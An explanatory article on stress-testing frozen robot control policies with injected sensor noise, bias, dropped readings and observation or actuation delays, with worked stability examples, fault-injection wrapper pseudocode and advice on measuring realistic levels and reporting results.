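# Observation noise, sensor delay and actuation latency as stress tests for control policies

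## Why a good controller can fail when its readings are late or noisy

A control policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into commands for actuators, which on most robots are electric motors. It works in a loop. Sensors measure a body, for instance the joint angles and joint speeds of a legged robot, and the policy computes a command from the measurements. The actuators turn the command into force, the body moves, and the sensors measure it again. One cycle in which the policy reads the sensors and issues a command is a control step, and its length differs between tasks. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of a policy that runs 10 to 50 times a second, so that a control step lasts 20 to 100 milliseconds.

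Every sensor adds some error, and the body keeps moving while the system measures, computes and transmits. A stress test deliberately adds such errors and delays, usually in a simulator, and measures how much of the policy's score remains. A policy with an excellent score under clean conditions can lose most of it to a delay of a few hundredths of a second. The problem comes from feedback itself, and control engineers understood it long before anyone trained a neural network to walk.

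Many current policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a learning algorithm, the agent, tries out commands and adjusts the policy towards higher reward. Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018), in *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot*, give the standard formal picture, the Markov decision process. At each step the agent receives the state of its environment and a reward, which is a single number. The policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions in that state, and the agent draws one. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a new reward, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. The return is the total reward that a policy collects in one episode, that is, in one run of the task from start to finish. (Formal definitions, theirs among them, often shrink later rewards by a discount factor.)

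Much of the testing uses simulated locomotion. A physics engine, a program that computes how jointed bodies move under force and contact, simulates a hopper, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid, and the policy sets the torque at each joint many times a second. The reward increases with forward motion and decreases with whatever the designer wants less of. For locomotion, Lee advises balancing the tracking of a commanded speed against energy use, slippage and unsafe body motion.

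In a frozen-policy test, the experimenter switches off learning in a trained policy, adds a perturbation to the control loop, and compares the return with the nominal return. The nominal return is what the same policy gets in the unperturbed simulator where it was trained. If the policy kept learning, it could adapt to the perturbation, and its return would then reflect how hard the task had become more than how much the original policy depended on clean conditions.

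### Exact readings and immediate commands

The Markov decision process assumes that execution is synchronous. As *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes it, the state the agent observed stays the same until the action takes effect.

Simulators satisfy this assumption by construction. In a typical simulated control step, as Mahmood and colleagues describe it, the program computes the motor command from the agent's last action, advances the physics by a fixed interval, extracts the sensor values, and assembles the observation and reward. The agent then makes a learning update, if one is due, and chooses its next action. Simulated time passes only while the physics advances, so the robot would stay frozen even if the agent took a full minute to choose. Lee likewise notes that when a simulator advances only after the policy returns an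 action, the action appears to take effect at once unless someone models the computing time.

A physical robot keeps moving during all of these computations, so the agent always works with old information. Lee defines latency as the time from the capture of a sensor measurement to when the corresponding control input takes effect. This definition includes sensing, state estimation, the policy's own computation, communication and the actuator's response. Two components matter for testing. The observation delay is the age of a reading when the policy receives it. The action delay, or actuation latency, is the time from when the policy issues a command to when the actuator carries it out.

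Simulated readings are as idealised as simulated timing. In the usual benchmark tasks, the policy receives the physics engine's own values for angles and speeds, with no error added. MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robot-learning research, once had a built-in option to add sensor noise, but its developers removed it in version 3.1.4, in April 2024. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2024) explains that users could not seed the random numbers, that sampling on several threads would give irreproducible results, and that the developers considered noise the user's responsibility. It adds that they knew of nobody using the feature. Many researchers add noise in their own code, so this does not show that they trained without it, but it suggests that the engine's own noise setting mattered little to users who made no special effort. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) reports that version 3.5.0, released in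 February 2026, introduced support for arbitrary sensor and actuator delays, using a buffer that stores past values. Newton, another physics simulator, offers actuator delay as an optional component, and if the user sets it to zero steps, the current command goes straight to the motor model.

Unless an experimenter adds noise or delay, the learning algorithm searches for the highest return in an environment where readings are exact and commands act immediately. The return does not penalize a policy for relying on these conditions, so training will move the policy towards relying on them wherever that brings a little more reward.

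### An example with one variable

A system with a single variable is enough to show the effect, and every number in it can be checked by hand. Let x be the distance of a body from where it should be, for instance the lean of a standing robot, and let it change from one control step to the next by the rule

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Here u is the command and w is a random disturbance, a push from outside, with average zero and variance W (the variance is the average of the square). Pushes at different steps are independent of each other. Without any command the error grows by 20 per cent a step and doubles in about four steps, so the body falls over unless something corrects it. The policy is the simplest one possible:

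u(t) = −K x(t).

K is the feedback gain, which is how much the command changes for a given change in the reading. Suppose the reward at each step is −x², so the best policy is the one with the smallest long-run variance of x.

With exact and immediate readings, substituting the policy into the rule gives x(t+1) = (1.2 − K) x(t) + w(t). Call the steady variance S. The push is independent of the present x, so the variances of the two terms simply add:

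S = (1.2 − K)² S + W, and therefore S = W / (1 − (1.2 − K)²).

The formula holds when 1.2 − K lies between −1 and 1, so the gain must be between 0.2 and 2.2. At K = 1.2 the bracket is zero and S = 1.00 W. At K = 0.5 the bracket is 0.7, its square is 0.49, and S = W / 0.51 = 1.96 W. No gain does better than 1.2, because each push arrives after the policy has issued its command, so the variance can never fall below W. An optimiser using this reward therefore returns K = 1.2, and by this score the cautious gain of 0.5 is almost twice as bad.

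Setting K = 1.2 cancels the body's own motion, because the command removes exactly the 1.2 x(t) that the next step would otherwise contain. Schuster (2025), in lectures on robust control, describes this as a general property of strong feedback, which in effect generates the inverse of the system it controls. He adds that such perfect control cannot be achieved when the system contains a time delay.

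Now let every reading arrive one step late, with both gains left as they were. The command becomes u(t) = −K x(t−1), and the rule

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − K x(t−1) + w(t).

Suppose a single push moves x from 0 to 1. The reading still shows 0, so the policy does nothing and x grows to 1.2. With K = 1.2, the policy then reacts to the old value of 1, and x falls to 0.24. But the next reading is the 1.2 from the step before, so the policy makes a large correction to an error that has almost gone. x overshoots zero to −1.15, continues to −1.67 and −0.62, then rises through 1.26 to 2.26. Each swing is larger than the last. With K = 0.5, the same push gives 1.2, 0.94, 0.53, 0.16, −0.07 and −0.16, and then dies away.

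Whether swings grow or shrink follows from a short calculation. Leave out the disturbance and try a solution in which each step multiplies x by the same number z, so that x(t) = z^t. Substituting this and dividing by z^(t−1) gives

z² − 1.2 z + K = 0.

When K is larger than 0.36, the two solutions are a pair of complex numbers, which represent an oscillation. They have the same size, or modulus, and their product is K, so each has modulus √K. The size of the oscillation is multiplied by √K at every step. For K = 1.2 this factor is 1.095 and the swings grow by almost 10 per cent a step, whereas for K = 0.5 it is 0.707 and they shrink by about 30 per cent. A loop with a one-step delay is stable only if K is below 1, so the gain that ranks highest in the clean simulator is too high.

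The variance for K = 0.5 takes two lines more. Let C be the average of x(t) times x(t−1). Multiplying the delayed rule by x(t) and averaging gives C = 1.2 S − 0.5 C, hence C = 0.8 S. Squaring the rule and averaging gives

S = 1.44 S + 0.25 S − 1.2 C + W = 0.73 S + W,

so S = W / 0.27 = 3.70 W. The loop holds, at nearly double its earlier variance. Some of that loss comes with the delay itself, whatever the gain: the best fixed gain for a one-step delay is about 0.58, and it still gives 3.56 W. (A policy that also receives its own past commands can do better, because it can work out from them where the body must be by now.)

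The cautious gain also fails if the delay is long enough. With readings two steps late, the same method gives z³ − 1.2 z² + K = 0. For K = 0.5 the largest solution has modulus 0.965, so the loop is still stable, but the variance rises to 17.6 W. With three steps the modulus is about 1.06 and the loop diverges. Lowering the gain further lets the loop tolerate only slightly longer delays. The gain must stay above 0.2 to overcome the 20 per cent growth, while the upper limit falls from 1.0 at one step of delay to 0.57 at two, 0.37 at three and 0.27 at four. At five steps the two limits meet, so no fixed gain works.

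This algebra is the same whether the delay comes before or after the policy. A fresh reading whose command takes effect one step late produces the same term, −K x(t−1), as a reading that is one step old and whose command acts at once. *DiAReL* (2023), a paper on training robot controllers to withstand disturbances, gives the general form of this equivalence, on the condition that the reward is delayed as much as the observation. That condition matters during learning, but a frozen policy doesn't learn from the reward, so only the total delay around the loop matters when testing one.

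Noise works differently. Let the readings be immediate again, but let the policy receive x(t) + v(t), where v is a random error of variance V, independent at each step. The body's true state has not changed; only the reading is wrong. The policy multiplies the error by K along with everything else, and the loop becomes

x(t+1) = (1.2 − K) x(t) + w(t) − K v(t).

The policy has turned a measuring error into a real push of variance K² V. Adding it to W gives

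S = (W + K² V) / (1 − (1.2 − K)²).

With a gain of K = 1.2, the state variance is W + 1.44 V, where W is the variance of the process noise and V is the variance of the sensor noise. With K = 0.5, it is 1.96 W + 0.49 V. The strong gain lets in about three times as much sensor noise as the weak one, and the two give equal variance when V is about equal to W. Above that level of sensor noise, the weak gain gives the lower variance, which reverses the ranking from the clean simulator. At V = W, the best gain is about 0.79, with a variance of 1.95 W.

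| Condition | Variance with K = 1.2 | Variance with K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, immediate readings | 1.00 W | 1.96 W |
| Readings one step late | grows without limit | 3.70 W |
| Readings two steps late | grows without limit | 17.6 W |
| Readings three steps late | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| Noise of variance V = W | 2.44 W | 2.45 W |
| Noise of variance V = 4 W | 6.76 W | 3.92 W |

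In the table, noise raises the variance in proportion to V. However large the noise is, it cannot make this linear loop unstable, because v does not depend on x. Delay can make the loop unstable because it changes the equation that governs the body, so a gain that worked without delay can drive the body away from its target. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, lists both problems as the bad properties of feedback: it can cause instability, and it feeds measurement noise into the system.

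Averaging successive readings reduces noise but adds delay. Lee warns that low-pass filters, which smooth out rapid changes, add phase lag, meaning that the smoothed signal runs behind the true one. In the example, if the policy with the high gain K = 1.2 uses the mean of the last two readings, the loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.6 x(t) − 0.6 x(t−1) plus the random terms. Its variance rises from 1.00 W + 1.44 V to 1.82 W + 1.80 V. Both terms grow because half of the policy's information is one step old and the loop now oscillates, which amplifies the disturbance and the remaining noise. Better filters combine each reading with a prediction of where the body should be.

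A reader may object that real training rewards are not as naive as −x². They usually include a charge for effort, and that is a fair point. The simulated arm-reaching task that Mahmood and colleagues took as their model subtracts a penalty for large torques, and the energy term in Lee's recipe for locomotion does similar work. In the example, let the reward be −(x² + ρ u²), where ρ sets the price of effort. Since u = −K x, the quantity to minimise is

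W (1 + ρ K²) / (1 − (1.2 − K)²),

which is exactly the variance under noise, with ρ in the place of V/W. A charge on effort therefore pushes the gain down just as training with noisy readings would, even in a simulator whose readings are perfect. How far depends on the price. At ρ = 0.1 the best gain is 1.10, still unstable under a one-step delay, and ρ has to exceed 0.26 before the optimum drops below 1.0. So an effort penalty can make a policy tolerant of delay by accident, and a designer who wants that tolerance has no reason to expect the penalty to be large enough.

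### How much delay an unstable body allows

A count of control steps depends on how long a step is. For a limit in seconds the continuous version of the example is more useful. Let

x′(t) = a x(t) − k x(t − T),

where x′ is the rate of change of x, a is the rate at which the error grows when nothing corrects it, k is the gain and T the total delay around the loop. Without delay the error shrinks whenever k is larger than a. For a physical sense of a, take an upright point mass on a weightless leg. Its fall grows at the rate √(g/l), with g the acceleration of gravity and l the length of the leg, so a rate of 5 per second belongs to a leg of about 39 centimetres.

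Trying x(t) = e^(st) turns the equation into s = a − k e^(−sT). With T = 0 the only solution is s = a − k, a negative number, and the error decays. As T increases the solutions shift continuously, and the loop reaches the edge of stability when one of them becomes purely imaginary, s = iω, which is an oscillation of constant size. Putting that in and separating the real and imaginary parts gives

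a = k cos ωT and ω = k sin ωT.

Squaring both and adding them gives a² + ω² = k², so ω = √(k² − a²). The first equation then gives the longest delay that the loop can bear:

T = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²).

The same result follows from a rule that applies to many kinds of control loop, which is that the delay margin equals the phase margin divided by the crossover frequency. The crossover frequency, here √(k² − a²), is the frequency at which a signal returns from one trip around the loop at its original size. The phase margin, here arccos(a/k), is the extra lag at that frequency that would turn correction into reinforcement. Raising the gain increases the phase margin slightly but raises the crossover frequency much faster, so the delay margin shrinks.

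The table below uses a = 5 per second. Its middle column shows how long an error takes to fall to about a third of its size when there is no delay.

| Gain k (per second) | Recovery time without delay | Longest delay before instability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1000 ms | 177 ms |
| 10 | 200 ms | 121 ms |
| 50 | 22 ms | 30 ms |

In a simulator without noise or delay, the controller in the bottom row does better because it recovers nine times as fast as the one in the row above, but it can tolerate only a quarter of the delay. The longest tolerable delay T is always less than 1/a, or 200 milliseconds here, whatever the gain k. If φ = arccos(a/k), the formula becomes aT = φ / tan φ, which is always below 1 and approaches 1 only as k falls towards a and the recovery becomes arbitrarily slow.

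A more sophisticated controller can tolerate somewhat more delay than the simple gain. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, study how much delay is tolerable for every linear controller whose behaviour does not change over time, including controllers that smooth, differentiate or remember their readings. They define the maximum delay margin as the largest τ such that, for any limit below τ, a single controller can keep the system stable at every delay from zero up to that limit. The margin is infinite for a system that is stable by itself, because a controller that does nothing is safe at any delay. For an unstable system it is finite. They cite earlier work showing that a system with one real unstable pole p (the a of the example) has a maximum margin of exactly 2/p. This is twice the limit of the simple gain, or 400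 milliseconds for a = 5, but a controller that approaches it reacts too sluggishly to be of much use. The margin is slightly smaller for unstable systems that first move the wrong way when a command arrives, as some steering systems do. In one of the paper's examples, a system with such a response and an unstable pole of 0.1081 has a limit of about 18.3, compared with 18.5 from 2/p alone.

The result covers only linear, time-invariant controllers. Nonlinear or time-varying controllers can in principle tolerate more delay, and a neural-network policy is nonlinear. The result also assumes that a single controller must handle every delay in a range, which is harder than handling one known delay with a memory of past commands. A frozen policy trained in a clean simulator is designed with neither a known delay nor such a memory, and it is tested on several delays after training with none.

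Delay can also hurt when the body is stable without control. If 1.2 is changed to 0.8 in the one-variable example, the body returns to its place unaided, and its variance with no control is 2.78 W. The optimiser again picks the gain that cancels the motion, K = 0.8, which lowers the variance to 1.00 W. With readings one step late, the same policy gives 3.46 W, so the loop is still stable but does worse than no control. With readings two steps late, the largest solutions of the characteristic equation have modulus of about 1.05, and the controller drives a body that would have come to rest by itself into swings that grow without limit.

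Delays of this size are common in practice. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites an estimate of about 100 milliseconds for motion information to travel from the light-sensitive cells of the human eye to the higher visual areas of the brain. *RealAnt* (2020), which describes a low-cost four-legged robot, reports that inexpensive USB webcams can add several hundred milliseconds. On the industrial arm that Mahmood and colleagues used, whose controller exchanges data every 8 milliseconds, a command correlated most strongly with the motors' target torque and acceleration two packets later and with the measured current three packets later, a delay of 16 to 24 milliseconds for actuation alone. Packets arrived 7.8 to 8.6 milliseconds apart over a cable, but 0.2 to 127 milliseconds apart over Wi-Fi. The limits above do not apply directly to this arm, because it is bolted to a bench and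 cannot fall over. But an actuation lag as long as the arm's would take up more than half of the 30 milliseconds the table gives for a loop with a = 5 and k = 50, before any delay from sensing or computing. Holding each command constant until the next control step adds a further delay of about half a step on average.

An unstable body needs a controller gain above some minimum, while noise and delay each set a maximum. If the body falls quickly enough, the range between these limits can be very narrow or empty. Lecture slides from Automatic Control LTH (2019), the control department at Lund University, list measurement noise among the factors that put an upper limit on achievable bandwidth, which is roughly how quickly a loop can respond. They also name unstable poles as a limitation that holds for every linear controller design.

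Unlike a controller with a single gain K, a learned locomotion policy takes in many readings, sets many torques, and responds differently in different postures. Its feedback gain at a given posture is the slope of the command with respect to a reading, and the linear analysis describes small deviations around that posture. Large deviations behave differently because motors have a maximum torque. Swings that would grow forever in the example level off, often with commands that jump between their extreme values (bang-bang control, which some policies show even without delay), or the robot falls and the episode ends. In both cases the return drops steeply rather than in proportion to the fault. The cautious gain also degrades steeply in the linear example, where its variance rises from 1.96 W to 3.70 W to 17.6 W and, at the next step of delay, grows without limit.

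## Setting up the test: what to inject, where and how much

A frozen-policy test puts a wrapper between the policy and the physics engine, leaving both unchanged. The wrapper is a short program that delays or alters each command before passing it to the simulator, and does the same to the sensor readings sent back to the policy. MuJoCo's newest versions can delay signals inside the engine, but a wrapper works with any simulator and keeps all the faults in one file that other people can check.

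The test is best run in this order. The tester first freezes the policy, including any running averages that scale its inputs, then runs it through the wrapper with every fault set to zero to check that the policy still achieves its nominal return. Next, the tester looks up the length of the control step to state delays in milliseconds, and takes fault levels from hardware measurements where these exist. The last step is to sweep each fault alone, with everything else clean, before combining them.

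### The wrapper and its faults

```
reset():
    true = simulator.reset()
    for each channel i:
        bias[i] = uniform(-bias_max[i], bias_max[i])
        walk[i] = 0;  fault_left[i] = 0;  last[i] = true[i]
    t = 0
    readings = [measure(true)] * (d_obs + 1)
    commands = [rest_command] * d_act
    return readings[0]

step(command):
    if t mod k == 0: held = command          # repeated commands
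    commands.append(held)
    true, reward, fell = simulator.step(commands.pop_first())
    readings.append(measure(true));  readings.pop_first()
    t = t + 1
    return readings[0], reward, fell         # reward: true state

measure(true):
    for each channel i:
        walk[i] += drift[i] * normal()
        if fault_left[i] == 0 and random() < p: fault_left[i] = n
        if fault_left[i] > 0:
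            fault_left[i] -= 1
            out[i] = default[i] if mode == "drop" else last[i]
        else:
            out[i] = true[i] + bias[i] + walk[i] + sigma[i] * normal()
            last[i] = out[i]
    return out
```

A channel is one number in the observation, such as one joint angle. Delays are measured in control steps, and a fault with its level at zero (or with k = 1) does nothing. Noise is added before sticking is applied, so a stuck channel repeats one noisy value exactly. In the reverse order it would still jitter, unlike a frozen sensor. Delay buffers are prone to off-by-one errors, and an easy way to catch them is to replace the simulator with a counter that returns only the current step number. With d_obs = 3, the wrapper must return 7 at step 10.

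| Fault | What the wrapper does | What it stands for on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| White Gaussian noise | Adds a fresh random error at every step | Electrical noise in a sensor |
| Constant bias | Draws one offset and keeps it for the episode | A joint encoder with a wrong zero point |
| Slow drift | Adds an error that wanders a little each step | A gyroscope whose offset changes as it warms up |
| Dropped reading | Substitutes a default value for n steps | A loose cable or a lost packet |
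| Stuck reading | Repeats the last value for n steps | A sensor or driver that has frozen |
| Observation delay | Returns the reading from d steps ago | Camera exposure, filtering, transmission |
| Action delay | Executes the command from d steps ago | Computing time, the data bus, motor response |
| Repeated command | Holds each command for k steps | A processor too slow to produce one every step |

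White noise and bias can rank policies in opposite orders. If every reading of the one-variable body from the previous section has a constant error b, a controller with gain K brings the body to rest where x = 1.2x − K(x + b), that is, at x = −Kb/(K − 0.2). The strong gain of 1.2 leaves it 1.2b from its target, and the cautious gain of 0.5 leaves it 1.67b away, whereas white noise disturbed the strong gain more. A policy that passes the noise test may therefore still lean or veer when a joint is badly calibrated. Bias can also be larger than noise on a real machine. The simulated joint-angle sensors in *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026) have a per-episode offset of up to ±0.05 and per-step noise of only ±0.01.

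Drift lies between the two. The wrapper implements it as a random walk, whose typical size after m steps is the step size times √m. After 1000 steps, drift is typically about 32 times the step size, so a step size that looks negligible can dominate the last seconds of a run.

The severity of dropped and stuck readings depends on both the fault probability p and the fault length n. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) varies both. In the wrapper above, a channel spends a share np/(1 − p + np) of its time in a fault. With p = 0.01, that is 9 per cent for faults of 10 steps and about a third for faults of 50 steps. Faults occur independently in each channel, so with the simulated hopper's 11 channels each at 9 per cent, at least one reading is wrong about 65 per cent of the time.

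A stuck sensor reading acts as a delay that grows by one step per time step until the fault ends. Repeated commands similarly add delay on the actuation side. If the actuator holds each command for k steps, the command is between 0 and k − 1 steps old, which adds an average delay of (k − 1)/2 steps.

### Choices that change the result

The effect of a noise level such as 0.1 depends on whether you add the noise before or after normalising the readings. Many policies receive readings normalised by subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation s. Noise of size σ added before this step reaches the policy with size σ/s, whereas noise added after it reaches the policy with size σ in every channel. Adding equal noise to every channel after normalisation is therefore the same as adding noise in proportion to each channel's standard deviation before it, and differs from adding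 the same amount to every raw channel.

The hopper task shows why the scale and definition of the noise matter. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page (the foundation maintains Gymnasium, a standard library of simulated tasks), an episode ends when the torso tilts more than 0.2 radians from upright, and the library clips the speeds it reports at ±10. An absolute noise of 0.1 is therefore half the fall limit in the tilt channel but one hundredth of the clipping limit in a speed channel. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark for training methods that aim at robustness, includes three noise settings on this task that all use the number 0.10: Gaussian noise with that standard deviation, uniform noise between −0.10 and 0.10, which has a standard deviation of only 0.058, and Gaussian noise of 0.10 times each channel's own spread.

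Scaling noise to each channel's spread is a reasonable first sweep when there is no hardware to copy, but it has two weaknesses. First, the spread depends on how the policy moves, so a policy with a smoother gait gets less noise. To compare policies fairly, the experimenter should take the spread from one fixed set of recordings. Second, real sensor error does not shrink just because a joint moves less. The humanoid settings mentioned above use ±0.01 for joint positions and ±1.0 for joint velocities, a ratio of 100. A large ratio makes sense partly because many robots compute velocity from the difference between successive positions. With readings 20 milliseconds apart, that multiplies an independent position error by √2/0.02, or about 70.

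Normalisation can also undo the freezing. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.stateful_observation* shows that, by default, Gymnasium's normalising wrapper updates its mean and variance at every step, during tests as well as training. Noisy readings raise the variance, so the wrapper divides by √(s² + σ²) instead of s. With noise as large as the signal, this would eventually shrink the true part of every input to 71 per cent of its usual size, which lowers the feedback gain of a roughly linear policy by 29 per cent. A lower gain tolerates noise and delay better, so the test would overstate the policy's robustness. The wrapper has a switch that stops the updating, but the experimenter must also load the statistics from training, because a new wrapper starts without them.

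The score should come from the true state, because a reward computed from corrupted readings mixes sensor error with the robot's actual behaviour. If a reward term is −(v − v*)², where v is the speed and v* the target, noise of variance σ² in the reading of v lowers the score by σ² per step on average, even when the robot moves exactly as before. Noise affects fall detection more. If the simulated hopper stands perfectly upright and the program checks the 0.2-radian limit against a tilt reading with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the reading crosses the limit on 4.6 per cent of steps, and the program reports a fall after about 22 steps on average. A wrapper that changes only what the policy receives avoids the problem, since the simulator still computes reward and falls from its own state.

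Delays can be constant or random, and random delays can be implemented in several ways. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026) uses a wrapper that draws a new delay of one to five steps at every step and returns the reading of that age. A reading one step old can therefore be followed by one five steps old, which was taken three steps before the first. On a robot with timestamped readings, the receiver could avoid this by keeping the newest reading that has arrived. If each reading takes one to five steps to arrive, with equal probability, the average age is then 2.5 steps, compared with 3 in the wrapper. Commands can also be delayed at random. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025), each packet carries commands for several possible delays, and the receiver discards a packet that arrives later than all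 of them.

*DeXtreme* (2022), a project that trained a robot hand to turn a cube, simulates irregular timing by keeping the old value with probability p at each step, so the value is on average p/(1 − p) steps old. It also updates the cube's position only every few steps, to imitate a camera's refresh rate, and starts each episode at a random point in that cycle.

For a frozen policy, a constant delay is the better first test. If a policy copes with one step of delay but fails at two, a random mix of the two will produce a score about halfway between, which hides the sudden drop in performance. Random delay belongs later in the sweep, with the same mean as a constant delay already tested, so that any further loss comes from the irregularity.

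The delay can also differ between channels. The humanoid settings delay joint positions and velocities by zero to two steps but don't delay the inertial sensor, which measures rotation and tilt. The policy then receives current tilt readings with old joint positions, a combination it may never have seen in training. For state augmentation, which gives the policy its recent commands, *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) concludes that the list of commands must reach back to the oldest part of the observation.

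The delay buffer is empty at the start of an episode, so it needs initial values. Gymnasium's delay wrapper, which supports only constant delays, returns zeros until the buffer has filled. In the hopper, a height of zero means the torso is on the ground, but the body starts upright at 1.25 metres. A policy that reacts violently to those first readings may fall because of the zeros, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the fall to the delay. Repeating the reset reading avoids this, and Gymnasium's wrapper for stacking successive readings does so by default. Chen and colleagues also return the reset observation, and they fill the action buffer with the policy's first command. The pseudocode fills it with a rest command instead, which means limp joints on a torque-controlled robot and a default stance on one that takes target positions. Any of these choices is defensible if the experimenter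 reports it. The value substituted for dropped readings raises the same problem, because a zero means the hopper is on the ground if it is inserted before normalisation and at an average height if it is inserted after.

To simulate delays shorter than a step, Chen and colleagues store timestamped readings and interpolate linearly between them. For a delay of n + f steps, with f between 0 and 1, the policy receives (1 − f) times the reading n steps old plus f times the reading n + 1 steps old. Interpolating noisy readings also smooths the noise. In the one-variable loop with K = 1.2 and f = 0.5, noise of variance V adds 1.80 V to the variance of x. If the wrapper interpolates the clean values and adds the noise afterwards, the contribution is 2.62 V. Adding the noise afterwards is closer to a real sensor, whose readings carry their full noise however late they arrive. Storing readings at the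 physics engine's own, shorter timestep is cleaner still because it avoids interpolation. *dm_control* (2020), Google DeepMind's software for simulated control tasks, counts its observation delays in those timesteps.

### Steps and milliseconds

A simulated control step covers several timesteps of the physics engine. In Gymnasium's Hopper it covers four timesteps of 0.002 seconds, or 8 milliseconds. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner in a plane, it covers five timesteps of 0.01 seconds, or 50 milliseconds, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page. A "one-step delay" is therefore more than six times as long in HalfCheetah as in Hopper. Both lengths are defaults, and users can change them by changing the number of timesteps per control step. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends a control step between 10 and 100 milliseconds, and Hopper's default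 falls just below that range.

To convert, divide the delay by the length of the control step.

| Task | Control step | 20 ms delay | 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (Gymnasium) | 8 ms | 2.5 steps | 12.5 steps |
| Franka arm opening a drawer (Chen and colleagues) | 16.7 ms | 1.2 steps | 6 steps |
| Unitree G1 humanoid (Chen and colleagues) | 20 ms | 1 step | 5 steps |
| HalfCheetah (Gymnasium) | 50 ms | 0.4 steps | 2 steps |

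A whole-step buffer cannot represent a 20-millisecond delay in HalfCheetah, where the smallest delay it can apply is 50 milliseconds. A policy that fails at 50 milliseconds might still work on a robot with a 20-millisecond delay. The same conversion from steps to time applies to every fault that has a duration. A sensor stuck for 10 steps is stuck for 80 milliseconds in Hopper and half a second in HalfCheetah.

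White noise also has a time scale, the interval between fresh errors. With a fresh error every 8 milliseconds instead of every 50, the policy and the body's inertia average out about six times as many independent errors per second. Holding σ² times the step length constant keeps the noise comparable when the step changes, so a step four times shorter needs twice the σ. This applies when the sensor's error is white at those rates.

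### Taking the levels from a robot

Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, show how to replace guessed levels with measured ones. They trained a running policy in simulation for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The policy sends a target position for each of the 12 joints 50 times a second. A simpler control law computes each joint's torque 200 times a second from the target and the joint's current angle and speed.

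To measure the delay, they sent commands through the robot's programming interface, timed how long the robot took to confirm that it had applied each one, and plotted the times as a histogram. They then delayed the policy's commands by 5 milliseconds in the simulator, which is a quarter of the policy's control step and exactly one update of the torque law, so no interpolation is necessary. They put the whole delay on the action side, reasoning that only the total matters. The timing covers communication but leaves out the time the network needs to compute a command and any lag in the robot's state estimator, the program that combines sensor data into body speed and orientation. Anyone repeating the procedure should time those too.

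For the noise, they recorded the state estimator's output during a cautious walk and processed each channel separately:

1. A Fourier transform splits the recording into frequencies.
2. Multiplying by the frequency levels out the spectrum, since slow motion otherwise dominates it.
3. The average power in the upper half of the measurable band gives σ for that channel. At 50 recordings a second, this half runs from 12.5 to 25 cycles per second.

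The method assumes that a slow walk puts little real motion into the upper half of the spectrum, so what remains there is mostly noise. It is cheap and needs no laboratory equipment. However, it counts the real high-frequency motion caused by feet striking the ground as noise, and it misses constant bias and slow drift, which are at the bottom of the spectrum. A stress test that uses these values of σ should therefore add a separate bias level.

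Miller and colleagues also report that training with noisy observations wasn't necessary for good transfer from simulation to Spot. They used noise anyway because it made the policies more robust and sped up training by adding exploration. But they also list noise modelling, along with friction and torque limits, among the things needed to reach their top speed of 5.2 metres a second, against 1.6 for the robot's standard controller. Both can be true if ordinary walking transfers without noise but running at the limit doesn't. They don't report a run with only the noise removed, so how much it contributed is unknown.

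I would not expect the first remark to hold for every robot. Spot's torque law updates 200 times a second from fresh joint readings, whatever the policy does, so a late or noisy target leaves this fast feedback intact. The policies for Gymnasium's hopper and HalfCheetah set torques directly, so all feedback goes through the delayed and noisy path. An experimenter should therefore state which loop the wrapper affects, because a 5-millisecond delay on position targets is a different test from the same delay on torques.

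Measured values are most useful when the test also covers milder and harsher ones. For a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, Chen and colleagues took an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and a command noise of 0.020 radians from hardware logs, and used both as the second of four test levels. That leaves one milder level and two harsher ones, so the test shows how much margin the policy has beyond the conditions on the current robot.

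### The measurement plan

Single-fault sweeps come first because they need few runs and are easy to interpret. Sweeping eight faults one at a time, at five levels each, takes 40 conditions, while testing every combination would take 390,625. The combined test therefore needs a few chosen points, and the most useful one sets every fault to its hardware value. The combined test is necessary because losses do not simply add. In the one-variable example with K = 0.5, adding the separate increases from a one-step delay and from noise with V = W predicts a variance of 4.19 W, but the loop with both faults has 4.63 W because the delayed loop amplifies the noise as well as the pushes.

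Reinforcement learning produces different policies from different random seeds, and two policies with equal nominal returns may react very differently to delay. Chen and colleagues train with five seeds, freeze each policy, and run 20 paired evaluation episodes per condition. The clean and perturbed episodes in each pair share a starting state, so chance differences in starting state don't affect the comparison. Each fault should also have its own random stream, as in their toolbox, so that turning on the delay doesn't change the noise draws.

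Confidence intervals should be computed across seeds, after averaging the episodes within each seed, because a hundred episodes from five policies give only five independent samples of the training process. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.24 standard deviations either side of the mean with five seeds, and 0.72 with ten. If the share of return that survives has a standard deviation of 0.2 between seeds, the interval with five seeds is about 0.25 either side of the mean. These intervals assume that the seed averages have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Near the point of collapse, some policies fall and others keep running, so a plot with one dot per seed shows the results more accurately than an interval.

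Return alone can mislead. The hopper earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, so a hopper that stands still for the full 1000 steps collects about 1000 points. That is close to a third of the 3234 that Chen and colleagues use as their expert reference, so a policy that keeps 30 per cent of its return under delay may have stopped hopping altogether. Distance travelled shows whether the hopper is still moving forward, and it can be calculated from the horizontal position that Gymnasium reports at every step. The experimenter should also report the share of episodes that end in a fall and the time until the fall. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so the experimenter has to define a fall, for instance as a torso turned upside down, and log it separately.

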